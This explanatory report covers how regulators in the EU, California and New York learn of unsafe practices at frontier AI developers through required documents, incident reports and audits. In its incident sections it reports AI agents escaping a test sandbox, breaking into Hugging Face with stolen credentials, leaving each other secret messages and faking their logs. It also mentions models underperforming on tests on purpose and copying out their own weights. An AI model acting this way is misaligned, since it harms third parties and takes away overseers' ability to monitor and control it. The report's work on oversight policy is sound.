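# How regulators find out about unsafe practices at frontier AI developers: audits, required documents and informal contact

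## What regulators need to know and how it reaches them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Between August 2025 and January 2027, rules take effect in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois requiring these companies to tell officials about how they manage severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and developers losing control of their models. Each law sets its own threshold. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year, while the EU's safety rules start at 10²⁵ operations, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies.

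Officials learn what goes on inside a developer mainly through documents the company has to write, incidents it has to report, informal contact such as briefings and voluntary testing, and formal audits. They also learn from employees who go to the authorities themselves.

Officials need these routes because a developer's staff know things that officials do not: what went into a model, which tests they ran and which they dropped, how well they cut the test machines off from the internet, and what the model does inside the company before any customer sees it. Officials start with the released product and whatever the company has put on its website. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, says that outsiders can see little of how developers build, test and safeguard their systems. It adds that public material rarely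 gives the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer does let outsiders in, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can shape the timing, the scope and what the outsiders publish.

Brundage and colleagues expect this gap to matter more over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use only and publish less to avoid helping attackers. When a system combines several interacting models, its final output reveals less about how it was produced. Future models may also deliberately underperform on tests.

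Publishing everything would not be a remedy, because some details are dangerous in themselves and others mean little without an expert to interpret them. Developers also have only a limited ability to anticipate the risks of what they build. A regulator can learn what the company knows from documents and incident reports, but somebody has to investigate directly to discover what the company never found out.

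### A dangerous model, an unsafe practice and an incident

A dangerous model is one whose abilities or tendencies could cause severe harm, such as a model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. An unsafe practice is a company's regular way of working that raises the risk of such harm, such as testing AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) on machines that still have a path to the internet. An incident is a single event, such as an agent finding that path during a test and breaking into another firm's servers, as agents did in 2026.

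A regulator can know about a model's capabilities, a safety incident or an unsafe practice without knowing about the other two. Tests of a model show what it can do but reveal little about how the company runs its machines. A break-in is reported only after it has happened. Unsafe practices are probably the most valuable thing to hear about, because they come before incidents and can keep causing them until someone changes the practice, but legal definitions of an incident tend to leave them out. California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: death or injury from loss of control over a model; a catastrophic risk that materializes; unauthorized access to model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) that leads to death or injury; and a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls. A badly isolated test machine does not meet this definition if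 no agent has yet escaped from it.

On October 16, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, National Security Agency and National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the agencies' definitions. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an outsider tricked the agent with a planted instruction, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and do not count the event as a control incident on that ground. Near-misses come much closer to revealing an unsafe practice than California's four categories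 do. The practices also include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but they are voluntary, so a developer breaks no rule by keeping its near-misses to itself.

### The steps from practice to action

A warning about an unsafe practice helps only if someone inside the company notices the practice and records it, the record reaches the regulator, and the regulator understands it and acts.

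At the company with the badly isolated test machines, an engineer must see the open path and think it odd, which is hard if the machines have always worked that way. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, the tendency of close teams to keep doubts quiet and explain warnings away. They also describe pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

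The engineer's doubt then has to be recorded, and someone has to be responsible for that record. California requires large developers to run an internal channel where staff who work on risk can report a danger anonymously, and to update the person who reported it every month on the company's investigation.

The record can reach a regulator in several ways. The developer can submit it in an incident report, if the matter legally counts as an incident. It can also include the record in a summary of the risks from internal use, which large developers in California send to the state every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. An employee can take the record to the authorities, or the regulator can ask for it. But a regulator that doesn't suspect the practice is unlikely to ask, so a request works best after a hint from another source.

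Officials need specialist staff to judge whether a disclosure, such as one that some test environments had outbound network access, is routine or alarming, and the new offices are small. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, although the state's financial regulator, which houses the office, had already assigned some of its own technology and cybersecurity experts to the work. Test results can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a check of an agent's final answer can miss a huge mistake in the steps that led to it, in a report La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

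The last step needs a legal power that fits the problem, and officials willing to use it on evidence that will seldom be complete.

The warning stops if any step fails. If each of the five steps after the first succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, about one unsafe practice in three would lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, and the steps are surely not independent, since a company that is slow to notice problems is probably also poor at recording them. But they give a sense of how much a single reform can do. A law that perfected the reporting step alone would raise the total only to 0.41. Some routes are more reliable because they skip steps. An auditor who examines the test machines directly doesn't need an engineer to have noticed the problem, and an employee who goes to the authorities doesn't need the company to file a report.

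### Detection lag and timely warning

Detection lag is the time from when an unsafe practice or incident starts to when the regulator learns of it. It includes the time the company takes to notice the problem and the time it then takes to report it. Reporting deadlines limit only the reporting time.

Suppose a company misconfigures its test machines on March 1, an agent breaks out on April 1, staff discover both facts on June 1, and the event counts as reportable. California allows 15 days from discovery, which makes the report due by June 16. New York will allow 72 hours, which would make it due by June 4. California could therefore learn of the misconfiguration up to 107 days after it began and New York up to 95, so a deadline one-fifth as long shortens the wait by only about a ninth.

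New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). In principle, a company therefore cannot delay its report by prolonging its investigation. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and that notice goes to an appropriate authority such as the police.

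A regulator may learn of an incident without learning of the practice behind it. New York's statute, set out in New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), prescribes a reporting form with four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A company could fill in all four truthfully without mentioning how it sets up its test machines. The EU's Code of Practice, which most large developers have signed, is a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act. It also calls for a root cause analysis, and signatories have up to 60 days after resolving an incident to file the final report.

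A warning is timely if someone can still act on it. The strictest standard is that it comes before the harm, and only that standard helps when the harm can't be undone. A later warning can still be useful if it comes before the company repeats the practice or releases its next model. In the example, a report in June is too late for the firm whose servers the agent entered in April. It is in time to protect others if the next round of tests starts in July, but already late if the company tests agents every day.

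A model can do harm without ever leaving the company, as Brundage and colleagues stress. Release is a convenient checkpoint because it has a date, and the EU code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model beforehand, but a warning just before release may come after months of risky internal use. Brundage and colleagues also caution that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. A quarterly summary can therefore be out of date long before the next one is due.

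### Audit, model evaluation, inspection and supervision

In public debate, people often use the terms "audit", "evaluation", "inspection" and "supervision" loosely. In a formal audit, an independent party checks a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria and writes a conclusion. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it may form part of an audit. In an inspection, officials or people acting for them visit a company or search its records to see for themselves how it works. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can gather non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it.

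Whether a regulator learns about the badly isolated machines depends on the method it uses. A model evaluation run on those machines could measure the model's hacking skill correctly without revealing the open path. An audit would find the path if its criteria covered isolation and the auditors had access to the machines. An inspection would find it if it was open that day. A supervisor might hear about it over months of ordinary conversation.

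### The bodies and their powers

The European Commission has the broadest powers, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies, even just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must show by other means that it complies. Kodama and Chen note that it may also face more requests for information and model access.

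In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, while the Attorney General enforces the law in court and can receive disclosures from employees. In New York, DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, will administer the state's RAISE Act from January 1, 2027, and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York has also opened a research center to test models independently, though Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

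The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Body | What developers must give it | Standing and sanctions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious-incident reports from code signatories within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; answers to requests for information; model access for evaluation | Enforcement since August 2026; fines up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Kodama and Chen; Stan |
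| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports within 15 days of discovery; summaries of risk from internal use, normally quarterly | In force since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation | Kodama and Chen; The Paypers |
| California Attorney General | No routine reports; employees may disclose dangers or violations, with protection from retaliation | In force | Kodama and Chen |
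| New York DIGIT office | Registration; incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | From January 1, 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Infobae; WRFA |
| Illinois, under SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus independent compliance audits | From the start of 2027 | The Paypers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by law; it tests models before release when developers agree | No statutory powers over developers | Brundage and colleagues |
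| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now CAISSI | Nothing by law; developers cooperate voluntarily | No permanent head | La Nación |

A body without legal powers can still learn a good deal. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But such a body has no power over a developer that stops cooperating, and the American one is also short of money. Now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration finalized a voluntary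 framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Congress may add federal duties. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarize in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes by the end of November.

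## The documents developers must write and hand over

European and Californian law requires frontier developers to write down how they assess severe risks, what their tests found and why they went ahead with a model. Officials receive some of these documents automatically and have to ask for others. They may see a few only in the version the company publishes.

The duties come from the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, and from California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Article 53 of the Act requires technical documentation of each general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 53*, July 2026 version). The *Code of Practice* (2025) adds a safety framework and a report on each model for companies whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. SB 53 requires a published framework, a transparency report with each release, and regular summaries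 of the risks from internal use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Document | Who can read it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready at release, with updates afterwards |
| Safety and Security Framework (EU code) | AI Office, without redactions; the public gets a summary if managing the risks requires one | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
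| Model Report (EU code) | AI Office, with redactions only for national security law; public summary on the same terms | By release, or up to 15 business days later; then normally every six months for the most capable models |
| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | Everyone, with redactions | Review at least once a year; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Everyone, with redactions | By release |
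| Summary of internal-use risk assessments (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |

### What the AI Office receives

The technical documentation covers how the company trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. For models with systemic risk, the company must also hold a detailed description of the architecture, the evaluations, the safety measures and how the model fits together with other software. It must keep this file for at least ten years after release. The AI Office sees the file only if it asks. When it requests items from the code's standard documentation form, it must state a legal basis and a purpose, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary. The file is therefore better suited to investigating problems the office already suspects than to finding new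 ones.

The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on model capability, and outline the protections each tier requires. At least one tier must be above what the current model can do. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This gives the AI Office some advance notice of dangerous models, although the code allows broad time ranges and probability distributions.

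The Model Report contains much more evidence. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, state what conditions would invalidate that justification, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how staff ran and scored the tests. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must show that it qualified for an exception. It must also describe how it has used the model, including to build or oversee other models, and how it plans to develop it over the next six months.

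Officials can check some of this against raw material, because the company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could expose a badly isolated test machine if they included a run in which an agent contacted an outside address. If agents do this in one run in a hundred, five random runs have about a 5% chance of including an example (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. Companies must also hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but this helps only if someone at the company has noticed the run.

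A company may also release its model with only an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape. It does not have to include the detailed test results, so the AI Office may not see those until about three weeks after customers start using the model.

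After release, the company must update the report if something materially undermines the report's justification, and the code lists near misses among the possible grounds. The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss that never qualifies as a reportable incident, but the company judges whether the near miss undermines the justification enough to require an update.

The code also requires a company to carry out a framework assessment at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if it has reason to think its framework is failing. The assessment covers any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. It is probably the required document most likely to record an unsafe practice. But the duty to notify the AI Office mentions only the framework and its updates, so officials may have to ask for the assessment.

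### What California and New York receive

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The law lets each company decide what to say about these subjects, so a developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessment by writing that it brings in third parties when it sees fit. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

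A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which, as Kodama and Chen point out, makes its published commitments legally binding. Each penalty is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a developer as "large". The rule may also discourage precise promises, since a promise to test every model before internal use is much easier to break than a promise to test when appropriate.

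A frontier developer must produce a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies publish alongside a model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, even if staff use it heavily. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

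The quarterly summaries fill part of this gap, because they concern internal use and do not depend on a release. Companies submit them confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, notes that SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to share the summaries. The law does allow it to pass incident reports to the federal government, for example. If two developers described the same weakness to different governments, officials might never connect the two accounts.

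SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to send that text to the state. The AI Office, by contrast, receives the European documents almost entirely unredacted.

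New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties once it takes effect. Kodama and Chen report that it requires a more detailed framework than SB 53 does, which should give officials more specific commitments to check.

### What a careful reader can detect

A missing test is perhaps the easiest problem to find. A reader can check the report on a new model for each risk and test that the company promised to cover in its framework. If the company promised to test for autonomous hacking but reports no result, it either skipped the test or left out the result, and an official can ask which. This check works better in the EU, where the AI Office is entitled to all the relevant results, than in California, where SB 53 requires only summaries. A short summary can make it hard to tell whether the company omitted a test or mentioned it only in general terms.

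Readers can find a changed threshold by comparing successive versions of the framework. Suppose one version requires extra security once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the next requires it at 80%. A model that scores 60% would trigger the extra security under the old version but not under the new one. The EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the company changed its framework. California requires a public justification only for a "material modification", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define this term. Companies there have 30 days to publish the change, so a company could release a model under a weaker threshold before outsiders have read the new text.

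Documents about successive models can also contradict each other. Martino Lena's Tech Policy Press article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) discusses the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Readers of the card for OpenAI's next model can check whether monitoring got worse again and whether OpenAI still released the model.

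It is harder to show from documents that a company did not follow its framework. Sometimes the company supplies the evidence itself, for instance by promising outside testing before every release and then reporting that no outsider took part. Usually, though, the California Attorney General would need facts from elsewhere, such as an incident report or an employee's account. Those facts would make the earlier paperwork more useful, because SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly claimed to be following its framework when it was not could face a penalty for the claim as well as for the breach.

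Researchers outside government have compared company documents with the European rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that relate to each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the code's third draft. The study came out on July 11, 2025, one day after the date on the final code, which reorganized the chapter into ten commitments. The comparison shows a regulator which measures had precedents in the industry, but it cannot establish that a company followed any of them, because the evidence is the company's own public statements.

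The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a similar comparison with the final code in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). It compares documents from eight developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) with measures such as the rule that a company may proceed with a model only after judging its risks acceptable. The frameworks it lists for the first five companies are dated between April 15 and September 22, 2025, and the version numbers suggest that at least four were revisions. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework therefore has to establish which version applied at the time.

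The institute's companion table on outside testing, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), shows the limits of such a check. Under the code, companies may not undermine outside evaluations by storing or analyzing the evaluators' test data without permission. As evidence for Anthropic, the table quotes the company's website, which says that external evaluators use a setting that prevents Anthropic from storing content. A reader can confirm that Anthropic made this statement and that it matches the rule, but someone would have to examine the company's systems to confirm that it stored nothing.

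### What the documents leave out

Under SB 53, developers must give Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they largely decide which assessments to carry out. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing these risks less thoroughly. If a company never examines how well its test machines are isolated, it has no findings to summarize, and Cal OES cannot tell from their absence whether the machines are secure.

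The published framework offers a partial remedy. It must describe how the company assesses the risks of internal use, and the company breaks the law if it does not follow that description. A developer that has committed to monthly checks of its test environments cannot legally drop them without changing the framework, but one that has promised to check only when necessary has wide discretion over when to do so.

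The EU code leaves companies less choice. They must assess at least four risks, which Kodama and Chen list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Their evaluations must also meet the state of the art. Even excellent evaluations may not reveal that a test machine is poorly isolated.

California may tighten its rules. Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to existing law, and the Institute for Law & AI has proposed replacing the summaries with quarterly risk reports. Large developers would have to report on every category of catastrophic risk and on risks from automated AI research. They would also have to disclose any finding that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose substantially above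 the level in the last report, they would have 24 hours to tell Cal OES. The proposal would make it harder for a company to leave out a whole category of risk, but officials would still depend on how thoroughly the company had looked for risks.

The documents also tend to present judgements as if they were technical methods. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. In one of her examples, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model declined a task in a capability test, evaluators could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than missing one.

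The choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule and 40% if refusals count as failures, so it would cross a 50% threshold only under OpenAI's rule. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible and acknowledges that the company disclosed it to some extent. She objects that OpenAI didn't present it in the system card as a choice about which error to prefer.

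She also points to decisions by company leaders. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Either decision could have come from good faith, commercial judgement or external pressure, and outsiders have little basis for telling which.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would enter each decision in the taxonomy, along with the principles behind it. The Office could then compare companies, identify consistent outliers and challenge their reasons, without prescribing the right choice. She suggests including the taxonomy in the next revision of the code and thinks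 officials could build a first version from public documents.

The proposal would probably do more to help officials compare companies than to give them new facts. The code already requires Model Reports to explain how evaluators scored their tests and how the company decided to proceed, and companies must keep track of their key decisions in case the AI Office asks. Officials lack a common format for comparing how different companies treat refusals.

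A taxonomy would also rely on developers to write their own entries. A company that stopped testing early to meet a launch date could enter a respectable scientific reason, and officials would need its internal messages or a candid employee to learn otherwise. The taxonomy would not capture practices that nobody chose, either. If engineers copied the network settings of their test machines from an older project and never reviewed them, the company would have no decision to enter.

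Regulators also need enough staff to read the entries. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the code's safety chapter have urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and they warned that no one there had the job of following frontier AI developments. A common format would save such an office time, as long as companies did not respond by sending it far more text.

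## Incident reports and the limits of self-reporting

Most of the required documents are due on a regular schedule or when a product launches, but incident reports are due after specific events, so they can reach officials between quarterly summaries. A developer has to send one only if it discovers the event and the event fits the legal definition. The European and American definitions differ so much that a company might have to report a break-in to the EU within five days but never have to report it to California.

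### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose models carry systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice does, but it binds only signatories, so a company that has not signed can argue about how much delay is undue. California's deadlines are in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces. The law firm Wiley summarizes New York's deadlines in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

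| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code, Measure 9.3 | Serious incident that the model caused or probably caused | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Dates, harm, chain of events, the company's response, root cause, related near misses | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
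| SB 53 | Critical safety incident (four kinds) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Cal OES; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident (largely the same four kinds) | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same four items as in California | DIGIT; in 24-hour cases, also the police or a public safety agency |

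When a reporting deadline starts to run matters a great deal. The California Assembly committee's analysis describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted text counts from the day the developer discovers it. Under the European code, the count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Under the code, OpenAI's five days would have started only once it had made that connection, or at least had good reason to suspect it.

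The rules also differ in what they require after the first report. Signatories of the EU code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then send a final report. In California and New York, a company that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. New York can change this without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets DIGIT write rules requiring further information after an incident.

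California also accepts incident reports from the public, so a company that found a developer's agent in its servers could report the break-in itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### An agent that breaks into another company

In rough outline, an agent under test got out of its environment, used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and copied some files, without injuring anyone or taking the servers down.

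SB 53 probably does not require a developer to report that files were copied. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so a purely financial disaster could qualify, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. The copied files would have to be extraordinarily valuable to meet the $1 billion threshold.

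The remaining category, a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls or monitoring, is the only one that does not require harm to have happened. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that follows an open network path is not deceiving anyone by doing so, but falsifying its activity logs to hide what it did would probably be deception.

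At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the exclusion for evaluations. But the wording of the exclusion does not cover every evaluation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and such a test is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI.

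About two weeks after the hearing, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their logs. One could reasonably argue from those facts that the deception category applied. OpenAI could reply that the episode did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. The statute lets the developer make the first judgement on that point, and if the developer decides that an event doesn't qualify, Cal OES has no report to review.

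New York's law would probably produce the same result, because its definition has similar harm requirements. The law's 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to events outside that definition.

In Europe, the company would probably have to report, but the legal basis is weaker than the code's precise deadlines suggest. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, meaning a finished product, although Article 55 applies the term to companies that provide *models*. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Copying files might qualify if the files contained personal data, but otherwise it doesn't fit the definition well. The Commission's guidelines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches,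 for which the code sets a five-day deadline.

However, guidelines do not bind the courts, so a company facing a fine could argue that the Commission had read the Act too broadly. It could also cite Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover an attack by the unreleased model alone.

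The EU and California differ just as sharply on stolen weights. The EU code expressly counts the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even when a model copies itself out. California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft has led to an injury or a catastrophe, however capable the model. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also covers weight theft leading to property damage, but legislators did not use that wording for the reporting duty.

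They also passed up the broader definition of an incident in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, the year before SB 53. That bill would have counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

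### When reporting pays

A company that knows an event is reportable still has to decide whether to report it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyze this choice with a simple economic model. Someone who has broken a rule can either report it and be sure of paying a penalty, or stay silent and pay a larger penalty, F, if caught, which happens with probability p. If they care only about the average cost, they report when the penalty for doing so is less than p × F. The state can set that penalty just below p × F and get the reports without weakening deterrence, because offenders expect to pay about the same either way. It also saves the cost of investigating those who report.

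SB 53 does not fine a developer for having an incident, so the cost of reporting one comes from lawyers, staff time, a possible investigation, lawsuits and perhaps a delayed launch. A developer that stays silent risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If we assume, for illustration, that it has a 20% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most $200,000 per violation. A company that cares only about money would report if doing so cost $150,000 and stay silent if it cost $500,000. If reporting cost more than $1 million, the company would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught.

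Vague definitions weaken the incentive further. If the company thinks there is an even chance that a court would find the event reportable, the expected penalty falls to $100,000. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A company that has trained a frontier model and earns $500 million a year or less must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't.

Other jurisdictions give companies more reason to report. At the same 20% chance of a penalty, New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations gives an expected penalty of $600,000. Under the AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €600 million, which gives an expected penalty of €120 million. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, but one this large could outweigh most of the costs of reporting.

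The chance of being caught also depends on the event. A hacked company has logs, customers and its own reasons to go public, as Hugging Face did, so the chance may be well above 20%. If an agent finds an open path to the internet but doesn't use it, only a few employees may ever know. With a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty under SB 53 would be $10,000, even if the law made the event reportable. Fines therefore do the least to encourage reporting of the near misses that would give officials the most time to act.

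Companies consider more than fines when deciding whether to disclose an incident. They may want to keep the trust of their customers and staff, and an employee who disagrees with a decision to stay silent can go to the Attorney General. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack although Cal OES concluded that no report was due. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, which made silence a much worse option. When KQED wrote about the attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta later disclosed its own incidents.

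It is hard to know how many incidents have gone unreported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. A count of zero could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies read the definition narrowly or that they withheld reports.

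### A company that does not look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but a frontier developer may not. If it runs thousands of agents and never reviews where they connected, it discovers no incidents, so it has nothing to report and the 15-day reporting period never begins. New York's reasonable-belief standard does not solve this, because the developer must first have learned the facts that would support the belief.

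A reporting duty can even discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a review of old logs has a 50% chance of uncovering a reportable incident, and that reporting it would cost $1 million. Under SB 53's maximum fine, the expected penalty for staying silent would be $200,000, so the company would not report the incident, and the review would add $100,000 to its expected costs. If the maximum fine were $10 million, the expected penalty would be $2 million. The company would then report what it found, but the review would add $500,000 to its expected costs, giving it a stronger reason not to search.

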